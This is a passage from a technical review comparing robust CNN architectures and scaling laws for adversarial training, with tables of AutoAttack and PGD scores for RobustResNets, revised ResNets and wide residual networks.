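The table gives the scores of the complete networks after 100 epochs of TRADES training, averaged over three runs. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained all nine networks themselves with the same settings.

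| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2M | 5.11G | 85.46% | 54.42% | 26.75% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5M | 5.20G | 84.62% | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0M | 10.8G | 85.80% | 55.49% | 27.68% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5M | 9.60G | 84.93% | 51.97% | 25.47% |
| RobustResNet-A3 | 75.9M | 19.9G | 86.79% | 55.84% | 28.48% |
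| WRN-46-14 | 128M | 18.6G | 85.22% | 52.63% | 26.28% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1M | 19.1G | 85.80% | 53.23% | 26.31% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147M | 39.4G | 87.10% | 56.29% | 29.00% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 38.8G | 85.51% | 52.80% | 26.12% |

(In one sentence, Huang, Lu and colleagues write that A4 has 39.4 million parameters. The correct figure is 147 million, as in their tables, and 39.4 is its FLOP count in billions.)

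The same scores can be compared at equal FLOPs or at equal parameter counts. The ratios below are the RobustResNet's parameters and FLOPs divided by those of the other network, and the leads are in percentage points under AutoAttack.

| Matched on | Pair | Parameter ratio | FLOP ratio | Lead, CIFAR-10 | Lead, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | A1 and WRN-28-10 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
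| FLOPs | A2 and WRN-34-12 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| FLOPs | A3 and WRN-46-14 | 0.59 | 1.07 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| FLOPs | A4 and WRN-70-16 | 0.55 | 1.02 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Parameters | A2 and WRN-28-10 | 1.07 | 2.08 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Parameters | A3 and WRN-34-12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Parameters | A4 and WRN-46-14 | 1.15 | 2.12 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Both | A3 and WRN-34-R | 1.11 | 1.04 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

At roughly equal FLOPs, RobustResNets outperform their WRN counterparts at every size with a little over half the parameters. A1 also uses slightly fewer FLOPs. A2 uses 13% more FLOPs than WRN-34-12, but doubling the FLOPs from A1 to A2 adds only 1.1 points, so the extra 13% accounts for very little of A2's 3.5-point lead.

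At roughly equal parameter counts, the RobustResNets have larger leads on CIFAR-10 but use about twice as much computation. WRN-28-10 trails A1 by 2.8 points and A2 by 3.8, so comparing it with A2 instead of A1 adds a point to the new design's apparent advantage. For the two larger networks that allow both comparisons, the increase is 0.3 to 0.5 points. Most of the lead at equal parameter counts still does not come from the additional computation.

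A3 and WRN-34-R are the only pair that nearly match in both FLOPs and parameters, because WRN-34-R also has a small last stage. A3 is 2.6 points more robust. This comparison removes the benefit of shrinking the last stage, which both networks share, but A3 is still deeper and narrower than WRN-34-R and uses a new block. The block alone adds about 3 points in a uniform network, so it could account for the whole difference.

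The lead over uniform networks is also partly due to their being weak baselines. AdvRush, a network whose block came from an automated search for robust designs, scored 52.90% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at about 5 billion FLOPs. A1 beats AdvRush by 1.5 points, roughly half of A1's lead over WRN-28-10.

#### Other training methods

Huang, Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with plain adversarial training and with MART, but they report only PGD-20 and CW-40 for these runs. Under PGD-20, A1 leads WRN-28-10 by 5.2 points with plain adversarial training but by only 1.7 points with MART.

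The difference is mostly because WRN-28-10 does badly with plain training. Its PGD-20 score is 3.5 points lower than with TRADES, while A1's is only 1.1 points lower. The two designs rank in the same order under all three methods, but the size of the gap depends as much on the training method as on the networks.

#### From A1 to A4

A4 has 7.7 times the FLOPs and parameters of A1, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 1.9 points higher. More than half of this gain comes with the first doubling, from A1 to A2. The next two doublings add 0.35 and 0.45 points, not much more than the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, the gain from A1 to A4 is 2.3 points and is spread more evenly across the doublings.

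Uniform networks improve even less with size. Their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by 1.1 points from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, and on CIFAR-100 the largest network is slightly less robust than WRN-46-14. A1 beats WRN-70-16 by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 with 13% of its FLOPs. Under this training recipe, choosing a better design for a small network raises robust accuracy more than making either design nearly eight times as large.

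### How much comes from the block and how much from scaling

In the supplement, Huang, Lu and colleagues report gains over uniform wide residual networks of about 3 points from the block alone, about 2.5 from scaling alone, and 3.5 or more from both, all under AutoAttack. If the two effects were independent, they would together add about 5.5 points, so about 2 points of the separate gains overlap. By these figures, scaling adds about half a point to a network that already has the new block, and the block adds about one point to a network that already follows the scaling rule.

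The published CW-40 results allow a more direct check at the largest size, because A4 and the last network in the block experiment use the same block, have almost the same FLOPs, and differ only in depth and width.

| Block | Uniform depth and width | RobustScaling |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54.52% (267M parameters) | about 56.3% (148M) |
| RobustResBlock | 57.78% (270M) | 57.9% (147M) |

Three of these scores are published. The fourth is an estimate, WRN-70-16's score plus the 1.8-point gain marked in the plot of the plain scaled networks, assuming that gain refers to this size.

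RobustScaling adds about 1.8 points of robust accuracy with the basic block but only about 0.1 with the new block, which is within the variation between training runs. Under PGD-20, the scaled network with the new block is 0.2 points less robust than the uniform one (60.26% against 60.48%). The gains on CIFAR-100 are also small, at 0.1 points under CW-40 and 0.4 under PGD-20. At about 39 billion FLOPs, almost all of A4's lead in robust accuracy therefore comes from the block, and the scaling rule mainly reduces the number of parameters, by about 45%.

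Scaling may matter more for small networks. In a plot by Huang, Lu and colleagues, a network that uses the new block at WRN-28-10's depth and width is about as robust as WRN-70-16, or slightly more so. WRN-70-16 scores 54.52% under CW-40, and A1, which also uses RobustScaling, scores 55.72%, so RobustScaling could contribute as much as about 1.2 points at 5 billion FLOPs.

Huang, Lu and colleagues do not explain the overlap. One possible reason is that the new block already makes a network deeper. It has three convolutions in a row where the basic block has two, and its later slices pass through several more 3×3 convolutions. If the scaled networks are robust because of their depth, a uniform network with the new block already has much of that depth and gains less from additional blocks.

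This would also mean that 0.7 may not be the best depth share for the RobustResNets. Huang, Lu and colleagues derived the stage splits from networks with the basic block and then applied the rule to RobustResBlock. Repeating the depth-share experiment with that block would show whether a shallower, wider network does equally well. Such a network would produce fewer activations and probably train faster.

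### Longer training and extra images

The 100-epoch recipe is well short of the best available training, so Huang, Lu and colleagues also trained some of their networks with TRADES for 400 epochs, averaged the weights over training, and used CutMix augmentation, which pastes part of one image into another. In a further experiment they added 500,000 external images. They compared the results with the best published scores for wide residual networks, which other groups had trained.

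The table compares the two designs at equal FLOPs under each recipe, using AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. RobustBench also lists three of the scores in the last row, and its entry for the A4 score is named WideResNet-A4.

| Training | A1 | WRN-28-10 | Lead | A4 | WRN-70-16 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 100 epochs | 54.42% | 51.66% | 2.8 | 56.29% | 52.80% | 3.5 |
| 400 epochs with CutMix | 59.39% | 57.50% | 1.9 | 61.10% | 60.07% | 1.0 |
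| Extra images | 63.70% | 62.80% | 0.9 | 65.79% | 65.88% | −0.1 |

The lead shrinks as training improves. It falls from 2.8 points to 0.9 for the smaller pair and disappears for the larger pair, although A4 has just over half the parameters of WRN-70-16. Another WRN-70-16 on the leaderboard, also trained with extra images, reaches 66.58%, 0.8 points above the A4 entry.

With the 400-epoch recipe, A2 effectively tied WRN-70-16 in robust accuracy (60.00% against 60.07%) with less than a third of the FLOPs and about a seventh of the parameters. Longer training therefore shrinks the accuracy lead at equal FLOPs more than it shrinks the saving in computation.

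Under the stronger recipes, uniform networks gain more from scaling up than RobustResNets do. With extra images, uniform networks gain 3.1 points from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, and RobustResNets gain 2.1 from A1 to A4. With 400 epochs and CutMix, the gains are 2.6 and 1.7 points. RobustResNets gain more under the 100-epoch recipe.

The number of parameters may explain this difference. At equal FLOPs, a uniform network has nearly twice as many weights, most of them in the last stage. When it trains for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, those weights seem to add little robustness and may encourage overfitting. More images and stronger augmentation may make them useful. If so, the advice to shrink the last stage applies mainly when training data are scarce.

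These comparisons are less controlled than the ones under baseline TRADES because different groups trained the two designs. Small differences in the training recipe could easily produce a one-point gap in either direction. It is also unclear whether the leaderboard's WideResNet-A4 is the complete RobustResNet-A4 or the plain scaled network with basic blocks.

In April 2026, that entry ranked 14th on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. No other entry uses a RobustResNet, so the leaderboard has no independent replication of the family's results. A controlled test would train A4, WRN-70-16 and a uniform network with the new block on the same extra images.

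## The width-to-depth ratio rule for networks with any number of stages

RobustScaling divides depth and width among exactly three stages, but the residual networks usually trained on ImageNet have four. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that this fixed split gives no guidance for four-stage networks. They replace it with a single width-to-depth ratio that a designer can calculate for any number of stages.

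### The WD ratio

For a network with $n$ stages, the width-to-depth (WD) ratio is

$$\text{WD ratio} = \frac{W_1/D_1 + W_2/D_2 + \cdots + W_{n-1}/D_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

$D_i$ is again the number of blocks in stage $i$, but $W_i$ is now the number of channels in the stage's 3×3 convolutions, not a widening factor. The sum leaves out the last stage because earlier work had found that reducing its capacity improves robustness. ResNet-50 has depths 3-4-6-3 and widths 64-128-256-512, so its ratio is

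$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{64}{3} + \tfrac{128}{4} + \tfrac{256}{6}\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}(21.3 + 32 + 42.7) = 32$$

To find the best ratio, Peng and colleagues sampled random networks with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels. Each network had about 26 million parameters, the size of ResNet-50. They trained the networks on ImageNet with fast adversarial training, which uses one attack step per batch and 15 epochs, and tested them with ten-step PGD (PGD-10) at perturbation limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

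Accuracy on clean images and under all three attacks fell as the width-to-depth ratio rose. When the ratio was close to zero, however, training became unstable and robustness also dropped. Peng and colleagues took the most accurate 10% of networks at each limit and found that the ratios these groups had in common ranged from 7.5 to 13.5.

The rule sets a target range for the ratio but no method for enlarging a network. Keeping the ratio constant means multiplying depth and width by the same factor, as RobustScaling does. RobustScaling's four networks have ratios between 10.9 and 11.8, so they satisfy the newer rule.

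### Channels per group

Peng and colleagues' revised ResNet-50 has depths 5-8-13-1 and published widths 36-72-140-270. Its ratio is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{36}{5} + \tfrac{72}{8} + \tfrac{140}{13}\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}(7.2 + 9 + 10.8) \approx 9$$

A bottleneck network with these widths would have only about 9 million parameters, but the paper reports 26.2 million. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group on nearly the same networks, explains the difference. The networks' 3×3 convolutions split the channels into two groups, and the published widths count the channels in only one. The full widths are therefore 72-144-280-540, and each block outputs four times as many channels as its 3×3 convolution has. A network with these dimensions has 26.15 million parameters, which matches the reported figure.

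If $W_i$ means all the channels in the 3×3 convolution, the revised network has a ratio of 18, which is outside the recommended range. This is still well below ResNet-50's ratio of 32, but about half of the apparent fall from 32 to 9, on a log scale, comes from counting the channels in one group instead of two. The same research group's CIFAR networks use ordinary convolutions, so their published ratios of 10.6 to 12.6 count every channel. A designer applying the range to a grouped network therefore has to decide whether to count all the channels or only those in one group.

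### Deeper or wider at 26 million parameters

For *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet, most with about as many parameters as ResNet-50. Seven of these trade width for depth while keeping the proportions among the stages roughly constant. The table gives their accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255. The ratios and FLOPs follow from the published specifications, and the ratios include all channels.

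| Blocks per stage | WD ratio | FLOPs | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-4-1 | 148 | 7.1G | 29.10% |
| 2-4-7-1 | 65 | 8.3G | 31.52% |
| 4-6-10-1 | 34 | 9.7G | 32.32% |
| 5-8-13-1 | 24 | 9.8G | 33.05% |
| 8-12-20-2 | 13 | 10.1G | 33.15% |
| 10-16-26-2 | 8.8 | 10.3G | 27.23% |
| 20-32-52-4 | 3.2 | 10.6G | 31.31% |

Making a very shallow network deeper improves robustness a lot, but the benefit then levels off. Going from depths 4-6-10-1 to 8-12-20-2 doubles the number of blocks and raises FLOPs by only 4%, and robust accuracy improves by 0.8 points. This agrees with the CIFAR evidence that deeper and narrower networks are more robust at equal FLOPs, but suggests that the gain from more depth is modest once a network has about twenty blocks.

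The sudden drop at 10-16-26-2 is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the single-step attack used in training but not stronger attacks. This network had the highest clean accuracy of the seven, 61.36%, but only 5.67% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its ratio of 8.8 would put it inside the recommended range, but counting per group gives 4.4, which better fits the reported instability near zero. The sampled networks may therefore also have been grouped and counted that way.

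Catastrophic overfitting is a known problem with single-step training, so the lower end of the range may depend on the training method. A network trained with several attack steps might tolerate more depth, but Peng and colleagues did not repeat the search with multi-step training.

### Where the average misleads

*RobArch* also includes a search over depths alone, with ResNet-50's widths. Each added block requires 218 million multiply-adds, whichever stage it goes into, so the difference in computation between two of these networks is proportional to the difference in their number of blocks.

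A network with depths 1-5-6-3 scored 31.46%, about one percentage point more than ResNet-50's 30.43%, with one fewer block and nearly the same number of parameters. Its WD ratio is 44, higher than ResNet-50's 32, so under the rule it should be less robust. Two other networks, 2-9-13-1 and 2-12-12-1, have almost the same ratio (22 and 21) but scored 32.84% and 31.45%. The less robust one has two more blocks.

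Averaging $W_i/D_i$ causes part of the problem, because one shallow stage can dominate the result. The first stage of the 1-5-6-3 network has only one block, so it contributes 64 to the sum, three times as much as ResNet-50's first stage. The average also ignores the order of the stages. The best network in the search had depths 5-8-13-1 and reached 33.33%. Peng and colleagues recommend this pattern, in which depth increases up to the third stage and then drops sharply. Reducing the last stage also helped on CIFAR, but a designer who followed only the ratio could miss this.

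The evidence on networks with more than four stages is limited. The best three-stage network in the depth search scored 33.24%, nearly as much as the best four-stage one, but the best five-stage network scored only 29.88% and the six-stage network 20.00%. With ResNet-50's widths, the later stages use so many parameters that the six-stage network has only one block per stage, so it is a poor test of six-stage networks in general. All the networks that Peng and colleagues finally recommend have three or four stages.

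### How much depth and width add to ResNet-50

In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues changed ResNet-50 one step at a time and trained each version three times with fast adversarial training. The robust accuracies below have standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.31 points.

| Change, in order | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10, 4/255) | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
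| ResNet-50 | 25.7M | 56.05% | 30.59% | |
| New depths and widths | 25.8M | 57.85% | 33.87% | 3.28 |
| New stem | 25.9M | 58.00% | 34.90% | 1.03 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2M | 60.22% | 36.43% | 1.53 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 26.2M | 62.02% | 39.65% | 3.22 |

The new depths and widths account for 3.3 of the 9.1 points, about as much as the change of activation. This first step also splits the 3×3 convolutions into two groups, so it is not purely a change of scale. Most of the gain comes from the depths. In *RobArch*, setting the depths to 5-8-13-1 with ResNet-50's original widths raised robust accuracy from 30.43% to 33.33%, and then grouping the convolutions and adjusting the widths raised it to 33.94%.

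These comparisons match parameters but not FLOPs. As in the CIFAR networks, blocks in the last stage have the most weights but need no more computation than the others. Replacing two of them with thirteen blocks in the earlier stages therefore increases the total from 16 blocks to 27 while barely changing the parameter count. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* lists ResNet-50 at 4.1 billion multiply-adds and 11.1 million activations per image. The 27-block network has about 6.5 billion multiply-adds and 17.7 million activations, roughly 60% more of each.

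ResNet-101 is a fairer comparison. With the same training, it scored 33.90% using 7.8 billion FLOPs, and the network with the new depths and widths scored practically the same using about 6.6 billion. If robust accuracy rises evenly with each doubling of compute between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, a standard ResNet with 6.6 billion FLOPs would score about 33.0%. The new depths and widths would then add a little under 1 point at equal FLOPs, and the other 2.4 points would come from additional computation.

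The full set of changes does much better than this. Peng and colleagues narrowed the network to make room for the squeeze-and-excitation modules, so the finished version needs about 6.2 billion FLOPs, counted layer by layer. It scores 39.65%, 5.8 points higher than ResNet-101, with a fifth less computation.

The new stem has 96 output channels instead of 64. It also drops the pooling layer that halves the resolution before the first stage, so the first residual block does the halving instead. An alternative "patchify" stem, which cuts the image into non-overlapping squares as vision transformers do, improved on ResNet-50 by 1.1 points, against 2.5 for delaying the halving alone. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, also found that replacing a patch stem with a convolutional one makes a significant difference to robustness.

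### From 26 to 104 million parameters

In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues also enlarged their final network, which had a robust accuracy of 39.88%, to 46 million parameters in three ways. Robust accuracy rose to 41.00% with 5×5 convolutions, 41.43% with widening, and 42.06% with deepening to 7-11-18-1.

They describe the third option as a change in depth, but the specifications show that its channels also increased by about 17%. It is therefore an example of compound scaling, with depth multiplied by 1.4. The network it is compared with is 1.33 times as wide as the original and no deeper. The two have nearly the same number of parameters, but the compound-scaled network needs 4% more computation (about 11.2 billion FLOPs, compared with 10.8 billion). Compound scaling gained 0.6 points more than widening alone. Of the group's ImageNet experiments, this comes closest to a test of compound scaling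 at equal computation, though it compares only one pair of networks trained with a single attack step.

The WD ratio would not have helped to choose between the two networks, because both fall within the range. The deeper network has a ratio of 7.6 and the wider one 12, counted per group as in *Robust Principles*.

At 104 million parameters, however, the wider network scored higher than the deeper ones. Widening the 46-million-parameter network by about half raised its score to 43.81%, while two deeper, narrower networks with 104 million parameters reached 43.09% and 42.85%. Peng and colleagues conclude that depth should increase first, until it stops helping, and then width. Their results at the two sizes do not show whether depth would stop helping at the same point under multi-step training.

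### The full recipe under AutoAttack

For the final tests, Peng and colleagues switched to standard multi-step adversarial training and measured robustness with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, they also trained with images from a generative model. Their main tables list parameter counts but not FLOPs, so the FLOPs below for the revised networks are calculated from the layer specifications, using the doubled widths for ImageNet. WRN-101-2 is a ResNet-101 whose 3×3 convolutions are twice as wide.

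| Standard network | Training data | Parameters, standard and revised | FLOPs, standard and revised | AutoAttack, standard | AutoAttack, revised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 26M, 26M | 4.1G, 6.2G | 34.96% | 44.14% | 9.18 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 45M, 46M | 7.8G, 11.2G | 39.78% | 46.26% | 6.48 |
| WRN-101-2 | ImageNet | 127M, 104M | 22.8G, 25.5G | 42.00% | 48.94% | 6.94 |
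| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 1M generated images | 37M, 37M | 5.2G, 9.8G | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |
| WRN-34-12 | CIFAR-10, 1M generated images | 67M, 67M | 9.6G, 16.2G | 62.83% | 65.71% | 2.88 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10, 1M generated images | 267M, 267M | 38.8G, 60.5G | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10, 50M generated images | 267M, 267M | 38.8G, 60.5G | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

Every revised network uses more computation than its standard counterpart, from 12% more for WRN-101-2 to nearly twice as much for WRN-28-10. This alone cannot explain the gains, because revised networks also beat standard networks in other rows that use similar or more computation. The revised ResNet-50 beats the standard ResNet-101 by 4.4 points with a fifth fewer FLOPs, and the revised WRN-28-10 beats the standard WRN-34-12 by 2.3 points with nearly equal FLOPs and little more than half the parameters.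 The extra computation does inflate the gains at equal parameter counts, by about 1.2 points for WRN-28-10.

The scores don't separate the effect of depth and width from that of the new stem, the squeeze-and-excitation modules and SiLU, which the revised networks also have. Peng and colleagues measured the steps separately only on ImageNet, with fast training and PGD-10, so no such breakdown exists for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, depth and width contributed 36% of the gain at equal parameter counts. If the same share held for AutoAttack, they would account for 3.3 of the 9.2 points ResNet-50 gained, before any correction for FLOPs.

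The gain for WRN-70-16 shrinks from 1.31 points to 0.38 when the number of generated images rises from 1 million to 50 million, although the revised network uses 56% more computation in both cases. Either the better-trained standard network leaves less room for improvement, or the revised design matters less when data are plentiful. RobustResNet's lead over uniform networks also shrank with more training data.

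The gain from the revised design depends on the training method, even without generated images. For WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the design gains 3.51 points under AutoAttack with plain adversarial training, 0.51 with MART and 0.31 with TRADES. The paper describes the improvements on CIFAR as a consistent 1 to 3 points, but the TRADES gain is about the size of the variation between training runs that Huang, Lu and colleagues measured for this network. With TRADES, nearly doubling the FLOPs and applying all the changes at once brought no clear benefit.

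On ImageNet, the three revised networks have the same scores as the three in *RobArch*, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. Later work has scored much higher by training at larger scale. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports an AutoAttack score 11.4 points above the previous ImageNet record, from a large vision transformer trained on a web-scale collection of images.

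### The dispute over squeeze-and-excitation

Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the squeeze-and-excitation module reduced robustness on CIFAR-10 until they added a skip connection around it. Peng and colleagues found that the standard module raised ResNet-50's PGD-10 accuracy on ImageNet by 2 points, and they consider the extra skip unnecessary.

They blame the reduction ratio $r$, the factor by which the module's small network cuts the number of channels before restoring it. According to Peng and colleagues, the other group had tested the standard module only with $r = 16$. They trained WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10 with a range of values:

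| Reduction ratio | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 83.82% | 48.38% |
| 2 | 86.95% | 49.14% |
| 4 | 86.75% | 49.13% |
| 8 | 86.48% | 49.11% |
| 16 | 84.97% | 48.89% |
| 32 | 83.61% | 48.20% |
| 64 | 82.90% | 47.44% |

Strong reduction clearly hurts, but the table does not explain the disagreement. At $r = 16$ the module still improved robust accuracy by 0.5 points, whereas Huang, Lu and colleagues saw a loss of about the same size. Other differences between the experiments are probably the cause. Peng and colleagues used a network with basic blocks and plain adversarial training, while Huang, Lu and colleagues used a much larger bottleneck network with TRADES and a different attack.

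The position of the module could also matter. In their ImageNet networks, Peng and colleagues place it directly after the 3×3 convolution, rather than after the whole stack of convolutions as in the standard design. In their supplement, Huang, Lu and colleagues compare five arrangements, including the one after the 3×3 convolution, and prefer the version with the extra skip.

The ImageNet module is also larger than one would expect from its ratio. With $r = 4$, it adds 2.17 million parameters to ResNet-50, which matches only if the reduction is relative to the block's input. That input has four times as many channels as the 3×3 convolution, so dividing by 4 leaves as many channels as the convolution has, and the module does not compress the convolution's output. Some of the 2-point gain may come from the extra 8% of parameters. When Peng and colleagues narrowed the rest of the network to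 make room for the module, it still added 1.5 points.

The extra skip may prevent a small module from hurting performance. RobustResBlock has this skip and works well with a reduction ratio of 64, the worst value in the table. A large module may not need the skip, judging by Peng and colleagues' results, but they did not test the skip at any ratio. Training the revised ResNet-50 with and without the skip would show whether it still helps at $r = 4$.

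## Dividing a training budget between model size and data

So far, a fixed budget has meant a fixed number of FLOPs per image. Total training compute also depends on how many images the network sees, so with a limited total, one can train a larger network or train a smaller one on more images. On CIFAR-10, this became a real choice once generative models could supply tens of millions of realistic images beyond the 50,000 in the original training set.

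Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how to split a training budget between model size and data. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from the numbers of parameters and images.

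### The cost of a training run

Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES with ten attack steps, which costs as much per image as 27 forward passes. The backward pass in each attack step computes gradients only for the pixels and not for the weights, so it costs about the same as the forward pass, and ten steps cost 20. One more forward pass gives the clean output that the attack tries to move away from. The weight update then takes two forward passes, for the clean and the perturbed image, and a backward pass through both, which costs four. Ordinary training costs about three forward passes per image, so adversarial training is nine times as expensive. (Counting passes without regard to their cost gave the higher factors of eleven and twelve.)

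For $N$ parameters and $D$ training images, they found

$$\text{Training FLOPs} \approx 7{,}822 \, N D$$

with an error of at most 1% across their runs. The constant follows from the layout of the networks. A uniform wide residual network performs about 146 multiply-adds per parameter in a forward pass. Counting multiplications and additions separately, as Bartoldson and colleagues do, doubles this to 292, and 27 passes give about 7,900.

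The constant therefore applies only to uniform networks. With RobustScaling's stage splits, a network performs about 298 multiply-adds per parameter, so the constant would be about 16,000. At the same parameter count and total compute, such a network could be trained on only half as many images.

### Fitting robustness to model size and data

The images came from three generative models run at different settings. Bartoldson and colleagues measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst set to 1.65 for the best. With rare exceptions, each network trained on each image once, so a larger $D$ meant more new images. Bartoldson and colleagues evaluated the networks with a 40-step attack, which gives robust accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

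The first method finds the run with the lowest loss at each level of training compute and records its $N$ and $D$. With good images (FID 1.76), the best $N$ grew as compute to the power 0.56 and the best $D$ as compute to the power 0.43. With ten times the compute, the best network would therefore be about 3.6 times as large and train on about 2.7 times as many images. With the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27. Additional poor images help less, so more of the budget should go to the network.

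The second method fits a formula to the loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. $E'$ is the loss that remains however large both become. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on image quality, and $E'$ rises with FID. The fitted exponents are $\alpha = 0.24$ and $\beta = 0.23$. The $N$ that minimises the loss for a given amount of compute is proportional to that compute raised to the power $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Since the exponents are nearly equal, network and data should grow at about the same rate.

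The table applies the published constants to the best set of images. The sizes are approximate because the constants are rounded. The accuracies are for the 40-step attack, converted from loss using a straight line that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their runs.

| Training FLOPs | Parameters | Images | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 21M | 60M | 66% |
| $10^{20}$ | 65M | 200M | 70% |
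| $10^{21}$ | 200M | 640M | 73% |
| $10^{22}$ | 620M | 2,100M | 76% |

A third formula adds a limit on how much imperfect images can help. It gives a similar split at small budgets, but at large budgets it assigns most of the additional compute to a larger network. All three methods imply that the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images, was too large for the amount of data used to train it.

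### Smaller networks, more images

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, with the same total compute as the record holder, which has 267 million. Because WRN-82-8 is 3.4 times smaller, it could train on 3.4 times as many images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the record holder.

This test was harder than it seems because WRN-82-8 falls in a range that was excluded when the second and third formulas were fitted. The excluded runs were those in which networks under 100 million parameters saw more than 10 million good images, where small networks did worse than the formulas predicted. Restoring those runs barely changed the constants of the second formula, and the result suggests that the recommended sizes are about right even in that range.

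A trainer can choose a network smaller than the recommended size without using much more compute. A network half that size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, though it must be shown about 2.2 times as many images. Each later use of the network then takes half as much compute.

Their best network, WRN-94-16, has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, including repeats. The training data had one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The run took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs by the cost formula. The second loss formula predicts a little under 74% for this network under the weaker 40-step attack, so the formula remains accurate with five times as many images as any run used to fit it.

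The same formula gives an accuracy limit of about 84% for the best available images and 90% for perfect ones. Part of the remaining 10% may be impossible to recover. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that WRN-94-16 got wrong, and the team judged that 727 of them no longer clearly showed the labelled object. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take roughly $10^{30}$ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect images.

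### How the networks got their shapes

The formulas represent a network's size as a single number. Bartoldson and colleagues chose plain wide residual networks because these are common in the field, although they knew that Peng and colleagues' revised design had scored slightly higher. They give no rule for balancing depth against width, and the eight networks used to fit the formulas do not follow one. Depth share is again the number of blocks divided by the sum of blocks and widening factors.

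| Network | Blocks per stage | Parameters | Depth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 4 | 6M | 0.50 |
| WRN-40-4 | 6 | 9M | 0.60 |
| WRN-82-4 | 13 | 20M | 0.76 |
| WRN-28-12 | 4 | 53M | 0.25 |
| WRN-58-12 | 9 | 122M | 0.43 |
| WRN-82-12 | 13 | 178M | 0.52 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11 | 267M | 0.41 |
| WRN-82-16 | 13 | 316M | 0.45 |

The first three networks get deeper at a fixed width. The fourth is three times as wide as the third but has less than a third as many blocks. Formulas that ignore these differences still fit the results closely, so shape probably matters much less than size and data in uniform networks. An effect of half a point would be hard to detect, though, because it would change the loss by less than 0.01.

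For the same reason, WRN-82-8's lead over WRN-70-16 may not come entirely from the better split between parameters and images. WRN-82-8 is also deeper and narrower, with a depth share of 0.62 against 0.41. A WRN-34-13, with five blocks per stage, would have had almost the same parameters and FLOPs as WRN-82-8 but a depth share of 0.28. Training it on the same images would have separated the effect of the network's shape from the effect of the split.

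### The return on compute

In the table of recommended splits, the first tenfold increase in compute adds about 4 points of robust accuracy, the second about 3 and the third about 2.5. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found a much lower return. They trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying the training loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, with and without a million generated images. They then divided the range of training FLOPs into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack score in each, and fitted

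$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, a gain of 1.4 points for a network that starts at 60%. The exponent is reported to only one significant digit, so the gain could be from 0.7 to 2.1 points. The fit is also loose, with an R² of 0.76.

The two estimates differ partly because the additional compute was used differently. In the 2023 runs it went to more attack steps, more epochs and larger networks, but never to training on more than about a million images. Bartoldson and colleagues used about half of every increase for new images. Robustness therefore seems to improve only weakly with compute unless the data grow too. Debenedetti and colleagues saw signs of this themselves, since networks trained with generated images gained more from compute than networks trained without them.

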